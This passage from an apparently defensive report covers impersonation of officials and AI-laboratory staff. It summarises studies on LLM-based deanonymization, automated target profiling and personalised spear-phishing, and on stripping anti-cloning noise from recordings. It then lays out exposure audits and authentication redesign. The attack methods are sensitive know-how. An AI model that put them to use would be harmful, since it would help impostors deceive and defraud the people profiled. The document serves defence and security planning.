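A minister's 40 speeches might mostly reveal her speechwriter's style. An impostor who imitated them in a text message would produce something like the stiff "Dear Ambassador" version. Researchers have hardly tested whether samples of one kind of writing help someone imitate another. Wang and colleagues always used samples of the same kind as the text they wanted to produce, and noted that few collections include several kinds of writing by the same person. Gupta and Ishihara left open whether reviews would help someone imitate emails.

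If the infrastructure engineer works on open-source software, anyone can read years of his comments on other people's code, written in the same abrupt tone he uses with his teammates. Hardly anyone edits these comments, and they also show whom he trusts and what he tends to object to. A security office that reviews only his talks and articles would miss the writing most useful to an impersonator.

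Leaked email is the worst case, because it supplies all three things at once. The emails that both Wang and colleagues and Zeng and Nini used came from Enron, an American company whose employees' messages to each other became public during the investigation into its collapse. Planners should ask which past breaches included their own people's messages, because deleting public posts won't make up for those.

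### Short messages

Short messages, such as the invitation to talk on Signal that someone texted in Marco Rubio's name, leave little room for style. The minister's text to Tom has 19 words, while Gupta and Ishihara's software worked with reviews of about 700. Almost everyone would write a seven-word message like "Can you call me on this number?" the same way. In Wellyanto and colleagues' games, the average message had seven or eight words, which may be one reason friends did so badly at telling each other apart.

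Recipients also have less reason now to expect a familiar style. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) examines how AI writing assistants can remove the habits that identify an author, sometimes leaving text that is hard to attribute or to recognise as AI-written. If the minister's staff already polish her messages with such assistants, a bland message in her name looks normal. According to *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though using AI to write them is now widespread.

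An impostor can therefore send a short, plain first message and do the rest of the persuading in a call with a voice clone. A longer written exchange is riskier, particularly if the recipient brings up something they shared with the person being impersonated. For example, Tom could ask which list she meant.

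## Judging what scattered facts give away when combined

An impostor would have to know which list the minister meant to answer Tom's question. Even to write the first message, the impostor needed to know that she and the ambassador use first names, that they had spoken on Tuesday, and that she writes to him herself instead of going through her aide. None of these facts is secret. An embassy's post about a dinner, a published diary and a newspaper photograph might supply most of them. *Aggregation* means combining traces that each reveal little into something that reveals or enables much more.

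### What facts add to a voice or a style

A voice clone makes an impostor sound like the infrastructure engineer, but the impostor still has to know whom to call. Facts about the engineer's relationships show whom to approach and in whose name. His travel shows when an unfamiliar phone number would seem natural, his projects give the impostor something to talk about, and his routines show which hour and channel would look normal.

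Suppose a conference programme lists an AI laboratory employee as a speaker in Lisbon on Thursday. A colleague has thanked him online for helping to move the laboratory's files to new storage, and his public code comments show that Priya, a teammate, usually reviews his changes. Together, these ordinary facts make it plausible that he would ring Priya on Thursday from an unfamiliar number about an urgent fix to the file move. They also discourage her from checking, because she would think he was about to go on stage.

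Some criminals already collect facts like these. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) lists eight groups and campaigns that have drawn on social media. One group, Scattered Spider, worked out employees' roles and connections and made fraudulent phone calls to IT help desks. Its victims included the casino companies MGM and Caesars.

### The mosaic theory and its critics

Under the mosaic theory, the US government may withhold a harmless-looking piece of information because an adversary could combine it with others. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the federal appeals court in Washington compared modern intelligence gathering to building a mosaic. In 2003 the same court let the Justice Department withhold the names of people it had detained after the 11 September 2001 attacks, partly because a full list could show terrorists how the investigation was going.

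President Obama's Executive Order 13526 (2009) let officials classify a collection of unclassified items, a practice called classification by compilation, but only if the collection revealed a further connection that the separate items did not, and that connection met the standard for classification. Similarly, the names and job titles of an AI laboratory's employees may all be public, but a table showing which 20 of them can copy the model weights reveals something that no single entry does.

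The legal scholar David Pozen criticised the government's use of the theory in a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*. He accepted that the theory was essentially valid, but argued that agencies were applying it in ways nobody could disprove. An official can always suppose that an adversary holds the missing piece, and a judge who doesn't know what the adversary holds can't show otherwise. Any fact can then look sensitive, even the name of a researcher's dog. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely instead of deferring to the agency. A security office that reasoned as the agencies did would have no limit on what it could ask staff to hide, including their co-authors, holidays and hobbies.

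One reply is to require anyone who calls a fact sensitive to explain what the adversary already has, what the fact would add, and what the adversary could then do. In national security the answers are often guesses. They are easier to check for impersonation, because the list of requests shows who receives each one and what proof they accept. A manager's name is sensitive if the help desk resets a password for anyone who gives that name and an employee number, but it doesn't matter for that request if the help desk always calls back on a number it has on file. The test is imperfect because a fact can make a request more persuasive without serving as formal proof, and nobody can list every request an impostor might think of. But it lets colleagues use evidence to challenge the security office's claims.

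### How many people fit the facts

Whether a few facts identify someone is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a laboratory has 3,000 employees, and an anonymous account on a discussion site seems to know a lot about its work. The posts reveal the author's city, where 1 in 50 employees live, and a hobby that 1 in 100 employees share. The city alone fits 60 employees and the hobby alone fits 30. The number who would fit both by chance is

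3,000 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.6

This calculation assumes that the facts are independent, meaning that employees in that city are no more or less likely than others to have the hobby. The 0.6 is the average number of people who would fit by coincidence. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for the probability of rare events, gives a 55 percent chance that nobody fits by coincidence, a 33 percent chance that exactly one person does, and a 12 percent chance that two or more do.

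An investigator who knows that the author works at the laboratory has good odds, because 55 percent of the time the author is the only employee who fits. But the author might be a well-informed outsider. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 such accounts belong to employees. The two facts identify the right person for 55 of those 100. For about 3,260 of the 9,900 outsiders' accounts, exactly one employee fits, and that employee is innocent. An investigator who always named the only employee who fit would be right less than 2 percent of the time.

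More facts change this quickly. The table adds a third and a fourth independent fact, each shared by 1 in 30 employees.

| Facts known | Employees expected to fit by chance | How often the only person who fits is the author |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.6 | 2% |
| Three | 0.02 | 34% |
| Four | 0.0007 | 94% |

The third and fourth facts are less distinctive than the first two, but they turn a nearly worthless guess into a fairly reliable one. An author who has already revealed two facts therefore takes a greater risk by revealing the next two than such ordinary facts would suggest.

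Facts about a person are often not independent. If the laboratory has a 60-person office in that city and 12 people there belong to its climbing club, 12 employees fit, not the 0.6 that the formula gives. A surfer in a city far from the sea is rarer than the formula implies, so a match there is stronger evidence. Related facts can also make an investigator overconfident. The author's city, local football team and train line are nearly one fact, so multiplying their shares would make a common combination look unique. Some of the facts may also be wrong because the author has moved house or lied.

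### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Language models can collect many such facts from a person's posts and search for someone who matches them. An impostor who linked an anonymous account to an engineer might gain years of unguarded writing, including opinions and private details that the engineer would never share under their own name.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site. The researchers knew who the users were because all of them had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, an AI agent with web access correctly named 226 of the users (67 percent). It named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer in the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

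The researchers also tried the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published in partly redacted form. Among 33 scientists who had described their past research, the agent proposed 11 names. The researchers judged nine of them correct but had no certain way to confirm the matches.

A test on Reddit shows that accounts are easier to link when they have more facts in common. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 people who had discussed films both in a general forum and in more specialised ones, and treated each person's posts in the two places as separate accounts. When set so that 90 percent of its answers were correct, their system matched the accounts of 3.1 percent of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned at least ten.

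A larger pool of candidates adds little protection. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at the same 90 percent setting, the system found 68 percent of the true matches among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000. A laboratory with 3,000 employees is near the small end of that range.

The researchers also considered accounts whose owners were not among the candidates at all. They calculated precision, the share of proposed names that are correct, with a formula that also fits the laboratory example:

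precision = (p × h) / (p × h + p × w + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of accounts whose owner is among the candidates. Of those accounts, h is the share that get the right name and w the share that get a wrong one. Of the remaining accounts, f is the share that get a name. With two facts in the laboratory example, p is 0.01, h is 0.55, w is 0 and f is 0.33, which gives the precision of just under 2 percent.

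Lermen and colleagues estimated that their system could identify at least 9 percent of matchable people at 90 percent precision even if only 1 account in 10,000 had a match. For that to hold, the system must wrongly name fewer than about one in a million accounts that have no match. They tested about 5,000 such accounts, so the estimate depends on having seen no false alarms. A true rate of 1 in 5,000 could easily produce none in a test of that size, and would make about 96 percent of the proposed names wrong. The system is therefore more dangerous to someone whom an impostor already suspects of owning an account than to a random employee. The tests probably also overstate the danger to careful people, since the Hacker News users had never tried to hide.

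### What an automated profile contains

An impostor who knows a target's name can use a language model to build a profile of that person cheaply. Casoria and Romano's system read the Facebook and LinkedIn pages of 14 cybersecurity professionals who had agreed to take part. It took about eight and a half minutes and cost about $0.16 per person. The participants then checked the extracted facts, marking 711 as correct and 15 as wrong, and identified 25 omissions.

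Precision was 711 out of 726, or 97.9 percent. Recall, the share of the available facts that the system found, was 711 out of 736, or 96.6 percent. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 97.3%

Participants had to notice the omissions themselves, so the true recall may be lower.

The system also inferred things participants had not stated, such as their interests, their tone, how careful they were about security and how much access they had at work. Participants rated the accuracy of these inferences 4.73 out of 5 on average. But people readily accept flattering or general descriptions of themselves, and Casoria and Romano did not ask participants to rate somebody else's profile for comparison. The score shows that people recognised themselves, but it does not measure how distinctive the descriptions were.

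Casoria and Romano then tried to measure susceptibility to social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up access or information. Each participant answered 12 questions by ranking four options based on the profile, while the system predicted the ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.36, meaning the system put about two-thirds of the pairs of options in the right order. It predicted the first choice 52 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing.

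Predictions were best for questions about how to communicate with the person (0.54) and worst for those about personal interests (0.23). This fits the earlier finding that a few writing samples reveal most of what an imitator can learn about style. The test measured how well the system could predict which approach a person would prefer. Nobody received a deceptive message, so it did not measure whether anyone would fall for one.

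In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used five language models to write 17,916 phishing emails, each aimed at a particular person. The models worked from up to 20 recent posts from each of 200 public Instagram accounts, and each email drew on one of five kinds of context: location, relationships, interests, mood or events. After the first few posts, each additional post added much less new information, and by the tenth it added little. Someone who deletes half of a long history of posts may therefore remove little of what the posts reveal.

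The researchers sent none of the emails. Other language models scored the text for qualities such as persuasiveness, and 70 survey participants rated how suspicious emails seemed on a five-point scale. Each participant rated some ordinary work emails, along with either a sample of the AI emails or real phishing emails. The AI emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. Participants who saw the AI emails gave the work emails an average of 3.11, so strangers found the AI emails slightly less suspicious than the work emails.

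These strangers could not tell whether the details were true. A typical AI email mentioned between 17 and 50 people, places, organisations and similar items, but only one or two came from the target's posts. The language model had invented most of the others. The target would know, for instance, that she had never joined the hiking club in the email.

### Whether personal details make people comply

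Researchers have also sent personalised emails and counted clicks. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), by Fred Heiding and colleagues, was an early test in which AI did both the research and the writing. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), covers 101 people in four groups. The click rate was 12 percent for ordinary spam, 54 percent each for emails by human experts and fully automated emails, and 56 percent for automated emails that a person had improved. The automated research was accurate for 88 percent of the targets.

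With about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The study therefore shows that they beat spam, but not that they equalled the experts. The emails came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model since replaced by several newer generations.

A much larger experiment gave lower numbers. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a phishing exercise on 7,741 employees of a German university. Their software searched the web for each person's email address and wrote an email based on the results, for about three cents per person. About 10 percent of people who received these emails clicked, compared with 4.1 percent for a generic email written by a person and 3.7 percent for a generic one written by AI.

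The gain from personalisation is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because all the personalised emails went to people with public information, while most of the generic ones went to people without any. Among the 600 people who had public information but got a generic email, click rates ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 percent, depending on the email and the amount of information. Personalisation may therefore have come closer to doubling clicks than tripling them.

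Czybik and colleagues also found that about 6 percent of the people with the most public information clicked on personalised emails, against 12 to 13 percent of people with less. When the software had more material, it paraphrased more and used fewer concrete details, so the emails became vaguer. The low click rate reflects a limit of the software more than a protection for well-known people. An experienced researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 randomly chosen targets, using the same kind of public information, and 24 of the 99 who received the emails clicked. The researchers used small models that could run on their own computer, and a stronger model might come closer to the human result. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably reduced clicks on every kind of email.

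In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails that used increasing amounts of information about them. The participants had supplied this information themselves and knew the emails were fake.

| Information used | Average rating for convincingness, out of 100 | Said they would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
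| Plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Plus responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Plus a coworker's name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The coworker and project made the largest difference. An employee can hardly keep these facts private, because other people know them and may publish them.

Wrong details had the opposite effect. One participant noticed a request for lesson plans that were not part of their job. An unexpected channel was an even stronger warning, and 58 of the 62 comments about it were negative. One person would have looked in the office chat program instead of following a link to a document, and another would have expected a phone call. Knowing how a colleague normally makes requests is therefore a useful check, unless the impostor has learned that routine too.

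Personal details may also make attacks harder for a security office to detect. Among people who would not have opened the link, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37 percent with the least personal information to 28 percent with the most, while the share who would only have deleted it rose from 14 to 20 percent.

Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *PiMRef*, generated 14,672 personalised emails from 681 public profiles to test email filters. Their own filter looks for the organisation a sender claims to represent and checks whether the email came from that organisation's official address. It caught 86.4 percent of the emails. Here a public fact, the official address, helps the defender, but it would help less against someone posing as a former official such as Lynne Parker.

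The studies measure quite different things:

| Study | What happened to the emails | What it measured | Real deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Sent to 101 people | Clicks | Yes |
| Czybik and colleagues | Sent to university staff | Clicks | Yes, after a general warning |
| Francia and colleagues | Shown to 180 workers | Ratings and stated intentions | No |
| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues | Shown to 70 people and to AI models | Quality of the text and suspicion | No |
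| Liu and colleagues | Run through filters | Detection by software | No |
| Casoria and Romano | None written | Accuracy of profiles and predicted preferences | No |

An earlier experiment, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), also measured real behaviour. It involved about 9,000 university employees but did not tailor each email to its recipient.

Even the studies of real deception leave out part of what an impostor does. Czybik and colleagues invented their senders, so nobody received an email in the name of someone they knew. Francia and colleagues' emails often mentioned the coworker, but none claimed to come from that person. Clicking a link is also a smaller step than resetting a password or sending a briefing note. Researchers have largely not tested how much a true detail adds when an impostor uses a familiar name to ask for something valuable.

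### Facts that other people hold

Most of these researchers worked from web searches and social media, but an impostor can also buy information from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information from public records, apps, purchases and other sources. In 2023, researchers at Duke University reported buying data about US military personnel from brokers for as little as 12 cents a record. Brokers have already combined some of the facts, so one record may include a home address, phone numbers and the names of relatives.

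Data breaches expose facts that nobody meant to publish. In March 2025 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that its journalists had used commercial search services and leaked customer data to find private contact details for senior US security officials, including the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. This helps to explain how impostors get the private phone numbers that seemed so important in the real cases.

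In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records covering 21.5 million people. The records included forms on which applicants for security clearances had listed their relatives, past addresses and foreign contacts. An official can change her phone number after a breach but not her birthplace or her brother's name, so such facts make poor answers to security questions and stay useful to an impostor for decades.

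Colleagues and relatives also publish facts about a person, usually with good intentions. A sister's wedding page names the family, a school newsletter shows where the children study, and a team photograph shows who works together. A person with no social media accounts can still have a detailed public profile written by others. Three facts made the Thursday call to Priya plausible, and the infrastructure engineer had published only one of them, in his code comments. The conference organisers and a grateful colleague had published the other two.

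## Carrying out an exposure audit

The infrastructure engineer could delete his own code comments, but he would have to ask other people to take down the rest. An exposure audit is for deciding which traces are worth that trouble. The auditor and the person agree on consent and scope, list the traces, grade each one, decide what to do about it, and later test whether the changes helped.

### Consent and scope

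An audit intrudes on someone's life even if every item in it is already public, because the auditor compiles the profile an impostor would want. The person should therefore agree to it first, knowing what the auditor will look for, who will see the results and when the laboratory will destroy them.

Employees may not feel free to refuse an exposure audit. European data protection regulators doubt that employees can usually give their employer free consent, so a laboratory in the European Union would normally need another legal basis for the audit. It could also collect only the data that the audit's purpose requires. In the United States, federal labour law protects many employees who discuss pay and working conditions online, and many states forbid employers from demanding the passwords to employees' personal accounts.

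A narrow audit can respect all of these rules. The auditor looks only at what a stranger could reach. The engineer sees the findings first and decides what happens to his own accounts, and the security office keeps the findings from his manager. The auditor leaves anonymous accounts alone, because the matching methods that Lermen and colleagues tested could let a security office identify someone who had criticised the laboratory. It is better to explain the risk and let people check their own accounts. Relatives have not agreed to the audit, so the auditor can note that a sister's wedding page exists without listing who appears on it.

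The list of requests also limits the audit's scope. An auditor can't tell a dangerous trace from a harmless one unless the list includes the engineer's three rows.

### Making the inventory

The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask OPSEC officers to review their command's web presence "through the eyes of the adversary". For an individual, that means searching their own accounts as well as their employer's pages, event sites, open-source projects, colleagues' posts, data brokers and known breaches. It helps to ask the person too, since they may remember a podcast appearance that a search would miss.

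GAO investigators searched this way for an audit of the US Defense Department in October 2025. They looked at the open web, at sites that search engines can't index, and at the dark web, a hidden part of the internet where criminals sell stolen data. In one press release, a military public affairs office had named and pictured a service member who had completed urban sniper training. Starting from that release, the investigators found photographs of the service member's family and a date of birth. They also found that an aircraft carrier's public affairs team had posted sailors' promotions, with ranks and photographs, in a private social media group.

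The service members had not published these facts and could hardly have withdrawn them. An AI laboratory's inventory should therefore include the laboratory's own blog, job advertisements and videos. For each trace, the auditor records where it is, who controls it and how long it has been public, but does not copy the content, because that would make the file more dangerous.

### Grading each trace

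The auditor then asks whether an adversary can collect each trace, whether it helps with a request on the list, and whether it is already too late to protect. All three questions come from the OPSEC process.

The auditor answers the second question by comparing the trace with what recipients accept as proof. The third answer depends on how long the trace has been public, whether anyone has copied it, and whether it expires. Next month's travel plans, for example, become useless to an impostor after the trip. An auditor who can't tell whether a trace has been copied should assume it has if it has been public for years, and act quickly if it appeared last week.

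The auditor can accept a trace if an adversary can't collect it or if it helps with nothing on the list. The auditor also accepts most traces that it is too late to protect, but tells the recipients to treat them as known to impostors. For the remaining traces, the auditor can *remove* the trace, *restrict* who can see it, or *replace* it with something less useful to impostors.

These grades can be wrong, because a harmless trace may become dangerous when someone combines it with another. The Joint Chiefs of Staff admit that there is "no way of specifically identifying" in advance which items will become critical. Their solution for military websites is a zero-based approach, in which a unit starts with an empty site and posts only what its mission requires. A laboratory could do that with its staff pages, but a person can't start their public record over. Grades for individuals therefore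 have to stay provisional, and the auditor has to revisit them when a new trace appears or the list of requests changes.

### Ten traces of one engineer

The engineer and the traces below are invented. As before, the help desk resets his password for anyone who gives his employee number and his manager's name, his teammate approves changes to access rules for anyone with a familiar voice who knows the project, and the colleague who manages model access accepts a name and a familiar tone as proof of identity.

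| Trace | Can an adversary collect it? | Request it helps with | Too late? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded conference talk, with copies on two other sites | Yes | Access rules | Yes | Accept |
| Voicemail greeting in his own voice | Yes, by ringing him | Access rules | Probably not | Replace with an automated greeting |
| Photograph of his staff badge, posted last week | Yes | Password reset | Probably not | Remove |
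| Professional profile naming his manager and the systems he maintains | Yes | Password reset, access rules | Partly | Replace with a general job description |
| Eight years of public code comments | Yes | Access rules, model access | Yes | Accept |
| Programme giving the day and hour of his next talk | Yes | Password reset, access rules | No | Restrict the timetable to attendees |
| A colleague's post thanking him for help with the file move | Yes | Access rules | Probably not | Restrict to the colleague's contacts, if the colleague agrees |
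| Home address, private number and relatives' names at data brokers | Yes, cheaply | None directly | Partly | Remove |
| Emails from a former employer, exposed in a breach | Yes | Access rules, model access | Yes | Accept |
| His dog's name | Yes | None | Yes | Accept |

Six of the ten traces need some action. The badge photograph comes first, because the help desk accepts the badge number as proof of identity and few people have had time to copy the photograph. Changing the voicemail greeting does little to protect his voice from cloning while copies of the talk remain, but it takes only a minute, and the greeting is closer than the talk to how he sounds to Priya.

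No recipient accepts anything in the data-broker record as proof of identity. Removing the record is still worthwhile, because an impostor posing as someone else could use the private number to reach the engineer, and because removal also helps protect his family. The dog's name would rank higher in the table if it were the answer to a security question on one of his accounts, and the simplest remedy would be to change that answer.

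The audit does almost nothing about the request for model access. Anyone can learn the engineer's tone from the code comments and the leaked emails, and neither can be withdrawn, so that request needs a different kind of proof. Identifying such requests is one of the more useful things an auditor can do, even though it removes nothing from the web.

### What removal services achieve

Many companies sell subscriptions that promise to find a customer's data-broker records and request their deletion. Consumer Reports' *Data Defense* (2024) tested seven of these services with 28 volunteers, four for each service. At the start, the volunteers had 332 profiles on 13 people-search sites, which are brokers that sell profiles of named individuals. After four months, 117 of those profiles (35 percent) were gone.

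Two services removed 4 and 6 percent of profiles, while the best removed 68 percent for $249 a year and another removed 65 percent for $20. The researchers also sent removal requests themselves for four other volunteers, which removed about 70 percent of the profiles, almost all within a week.

The average volunteer with a service went from about 12 profiles to about 8, and the average volunteer whose requests the researchers sent went from about 12 to between 3 and 4. Neither result does much to stop an impostor, who needs the home address or phone number from only one site. The researchers gave the services little information to search with, which may have limited the services' results. They also didn't check whether profiles that had disappeared later came back.

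In *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services*, He, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had 71 people, mostly students, each spend a month using one of four services that remove personally identifiable information (PII). On average, the services removed 48.2 percent of the records they found. One service didn't distinguish deleted records from records that had never existed, so the true figure may be lower.

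Many of the records weren't about the customer. The 25 participants who checked their records found that 41.1 percent were correct and 30.7 percent were about somebody else, and they couldn't tell about the rest. So if a service finds 100 records, between 41 and 69 belong to the customer. If it deletes correct and incorrect records at the same rate, it removes between 20 and 33 of the customer's own records.

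Using several services helps because they cover different brokers. He and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of brokers that two services share divided by the number that at least one of them covers. It averaged 0.21 across ten services. At that score, two services that each covered 300 brokers would share about 104.

California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, now offers a free alternative, the *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP)*, which lets a resident send one deletion request to every broker registered in the state. According to Jackson's *California's Privacy Delete Button* (2026), more than 600 brokers receive the requests and have to process them every 45 days, which should catch records that reappear. Brokers had to start deleting on 1 August 2026, when more than 300,000 Californians were due to have their data erased, according to ABC7 Los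 Angeles' *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026).

California is also strengthening the separate right to ask an individual business for deletion. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) describes a law that, from 1 January 2027, will require businesses to delete information they obtained from third parties as well as what they collected from the person. The law lets them keep a suppression list so that newly acquired data doesn't restore the record.

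If the engineer lives in California, these rights should make the data-broker row in his table easier to deal with. But an estimate cited by He and colleagues puts the number of brokers at about 5,000, roughly eight times as many as receive the state's requests. The tests of removal services also predate the platform, so they don't show how well it works.

### Copies and protective noise

Recordings are harder to withdraw than broker records, because viewers, broadcasters and web archives may hold copies. Some speakers add protective noise before publishing. The noise is meant to make any copies useless for cloning while being barely noticeable to people.

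Protective noise works against an impostor who uses the recording as it is. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 freely available voice-cloning systems and found that such noise made them substantially worse. But an impostor who gets a poor clone may suspect that the recording is protected and try to clean it before trying again.

*De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three kinds of protection held up against six cloning methods when the protected recordings were cleaned first. Existing cleaning techniques neutralised much of the protection, though they distorted the voice, which made the clones worse. The researchers then built a cleaning technique that did better, and warned that protective noise may give people "a false sense of security". *TTS-Guard* (2026) reports that the 2025 technique cut the effective protection rate of AntiFake, a well-known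 protection method, from 0.97 to 0.41. An impostor with several recordings can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 41 percent chance of failing, three attempts would all fail only about 7 percent of the time.

Newer protection may last longer. *Silence-the-Mimic* (October 2026) describes a method that takes one to four seconds per clip, while some older methods take between 18 seconds and two and a half minutes. Its rejection rate, which measures how often the clones fail to pass as the speaker, was 98.8 percent, and was between 91.2 and 99.6 percent after four common audio-processing operations. However, that test used only one cloning system, and the operations were much simpler than the cleaning technique that defeated AntiFake.

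*SceneGuard* (2025) argues that noise too faint to hear is inherently fragile, and proposes audible background sound that suits the setting. Such sound might be acceptable in a clip from a busy conference hall, but a minister's press office is unlikely to want it in a national address.

The speaker also has to choose the protective noise by the day of publication, whereas an impostor can download the recording and wait for better software to remove it. An auditor should therefore grade a protected recording as usable by an adversary. Protection might be worth adding if the engineer gives another talk, but it won't affect unprotected copies of the first.

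### Testing whether the audit worked

The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish measures of performance from measures of effectiveness. A *measure of performance*, such as the percentage of people who completed OPSEC training, shows whether people carried out a countermeasure properly. A *measure of effectiveness*, such as a fall in social engineering attempts, shows whether the countermeasure affected the adversary.

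Suppose the engineer, his colleague and the conference organisers make all six changes in the table, and four months later none of the traces has returned. The audit scores 100 percent for performance. To measure effectiveness, the laboratory could give an outside tester who hasn't seen the audit file a day to find the proof that each recipient accepts. Before the audit, the tester could have found enough for all three requests. Afterwards, the tester can't find the employee number, which blocks one request, but the talk and the code comments still supply enough for the other two.

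Counting attempts, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest, is less reliable for impersonation because unnoticed attempts go uncounted. The outside tester avoids this problem. Military doctrine provides for something similar in OPSEC surveys, in which outside experts simulate an adversary's intelligence work, and in red teams, which look at plans from the adversary's side.

The auditor should repeat the search after a job change, a new talk or a breach, and check again for traces that had disappeared. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat OPSEC as a continuous process, but such a process is easy to neglect.

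### Gaps in the US Defense Department

GAO found such neglect in the Defense Department, which wrote the doctrine. It examined ten of the department's components. Department rules require each of them to assess its risks in four areas: operations security (OPSEC), force protection (the safety of personnel and their families), insider threat, and mission assurance (keeping essential functions running). Eight of the ten had not shown that they assessed all four.

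| Assessments completed | Components |
|---|---|
| All four | Marine Corps, Special Operations Command |
| OPSEC only | Army, Air Force, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Could not show any | Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Security Agency |
| None | Navy, Space Force |

The Navy and Space Force blamed a lack of resources. The National Security Agency is a striking entry in the third row because its analysts' discoveries had led to Purple Dragon.

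Nine of the ten components also had gaps in their training. Of the 36 training documents GAO reviewed, 24 covered the risks of publicly available data, but 19 of those 24 were about OPSEC, and none dealt with insider threats. Responsibility was also unclear. A mission assurance official referred GAO to the department's chief information officer, whose office referred it to the intelligence and security office. An AI laboratory could easily have the same problem, with its security, communications and personnel departments each assuming that another was handling staff exposure.

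GAO made 12 recommendations. The department agreed with 11 and partly agreed with the other, which called for a review of its policies on publicly accessible information. The department said it had limited authority over what its people do online in their own time. GAO replied that a malicious actor doesn't care who releases the data, and that the department could at least reconsider its own press releases. Department officials also admitted they hadn't asked their lawyers what the legal limits were. In May 2026 GAO still listed all 12 recommendations as open.

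Most of these findings show which assessments and training took place, but not whether the components that completed all of it had become harder to exploit. The investigators' own searches come closer to measuring that, but GAO didn't repeat them to see whether anything had improved.

### Officials and researchers who need to be public

An exposure audit can also harm the public if it leads an office to remove or withhold recordings. Voters need to hear a minister explain her decisions, and journalists need the recordings later to check what she said. The Defense Department's guidance reflects a duty to keep the public informed, allowing officials to withhold information only if releasing it would harm national security or endanger service members' safety or privacy, or if the law otherwise permits withholding it.

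Deleting the energy minister's speeches would barely hinder a voice clone, so her auditor should accept that they stay public. The auditor can then spend the time on traces the public doesn't need, such as her private number, her aide's direct contact details and travel plans that her office publishes days ahead.

Researchers similarly object to hiding this material, because talks, papers and public code comments let other people check their work and help engineers find jobs. A laboratory that hid its staff would lose some of these benefits and might find it harder to recruit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest identifying who needs each kind of information and why. Readers of a paper need the method and the authors' names, but they don't need to know which author administers the computers that hold the model weights. Applying that test would keep most of the science public and remove some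 of the organisational detail.

Even sensible removals can attract attention if they happen suddenly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against drastic changes, because a change in procedure can alert an adversary. If an engineer's profile, talks and photographs vanished in the week he joined a new team, an observer could guess that the team was important. Removing material gradually, and for many staff at the same time, avoids singling him out.

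### Protecting the audit file

The finished file may be the best guide to impersonating the engineer, because it lists his traces, links them to the people who would act on them, and notes which ones can no longer be protected. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that a plan can fail before it is complete if nobody protects the planning, and the audit file needs the same protection.

Removal services can create a second file of personal data outside the laboratory's control. All the services that He and colleagues studied require a customer's full name, email address and city. Those that cover more brokers tend to ask for more, such as a date of birth, phone number or relatives. He and colleagues point out that a breach or sale of this data would make the services a privacy risk. Consumer Reports found that three of the seven services it studied had policies allowing customers' data to pass to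 a new owner if the company was sold.

Some services sell bulk subscriptions to employers. A laboratory that bought them only for people with access to its model weights would give an outside company a list of those people. Offering the subscription to every employee costs more, but the customer list then reveals little beyond who works there.

The laboratory can also keep fewer records of the audit. Once the engineer has decided what to do about each trace, the security office needs only a list of the requests that remain exposed and a date for the next test. The engineer can keep the list of traces, and the auditor can destroy any other copies.

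## Redesigning how requests are authenticated

After the engineer's audit, two requests remained that deleting public material could not protect, because their recipients accept his voice or tone as proof. Under redesigned authentication, recipients no longer treat a familiar voice, face, writing style or fact as proof. They can still stop a request because one of these cues seems wrong, but they always need other evidence to approve one.

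### What the NIST guidelines require

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for US federal agencies, and companies can adopt them too. In July 2025 it revised its rules on proving identity online, the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Special Publication 800-63-4). The guidelines cover logging in to computer systems over a network, not phone calls between colleagues, but much of their reasoning applies to those calls too.

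NIST's rules forbid systems from logging anyone in by comparing voices. Systems may compare faces or fingerprints, but only together with a physical device that the person holds. NIST restricts these features because they are not secret, strangers can often obtain them online, and the published error rates of matching software don't account for deliberate impersonation. But the volume on enrolment, which covers the first check of who someone is, still lists voiceprints among the features an agency may compare with its records.

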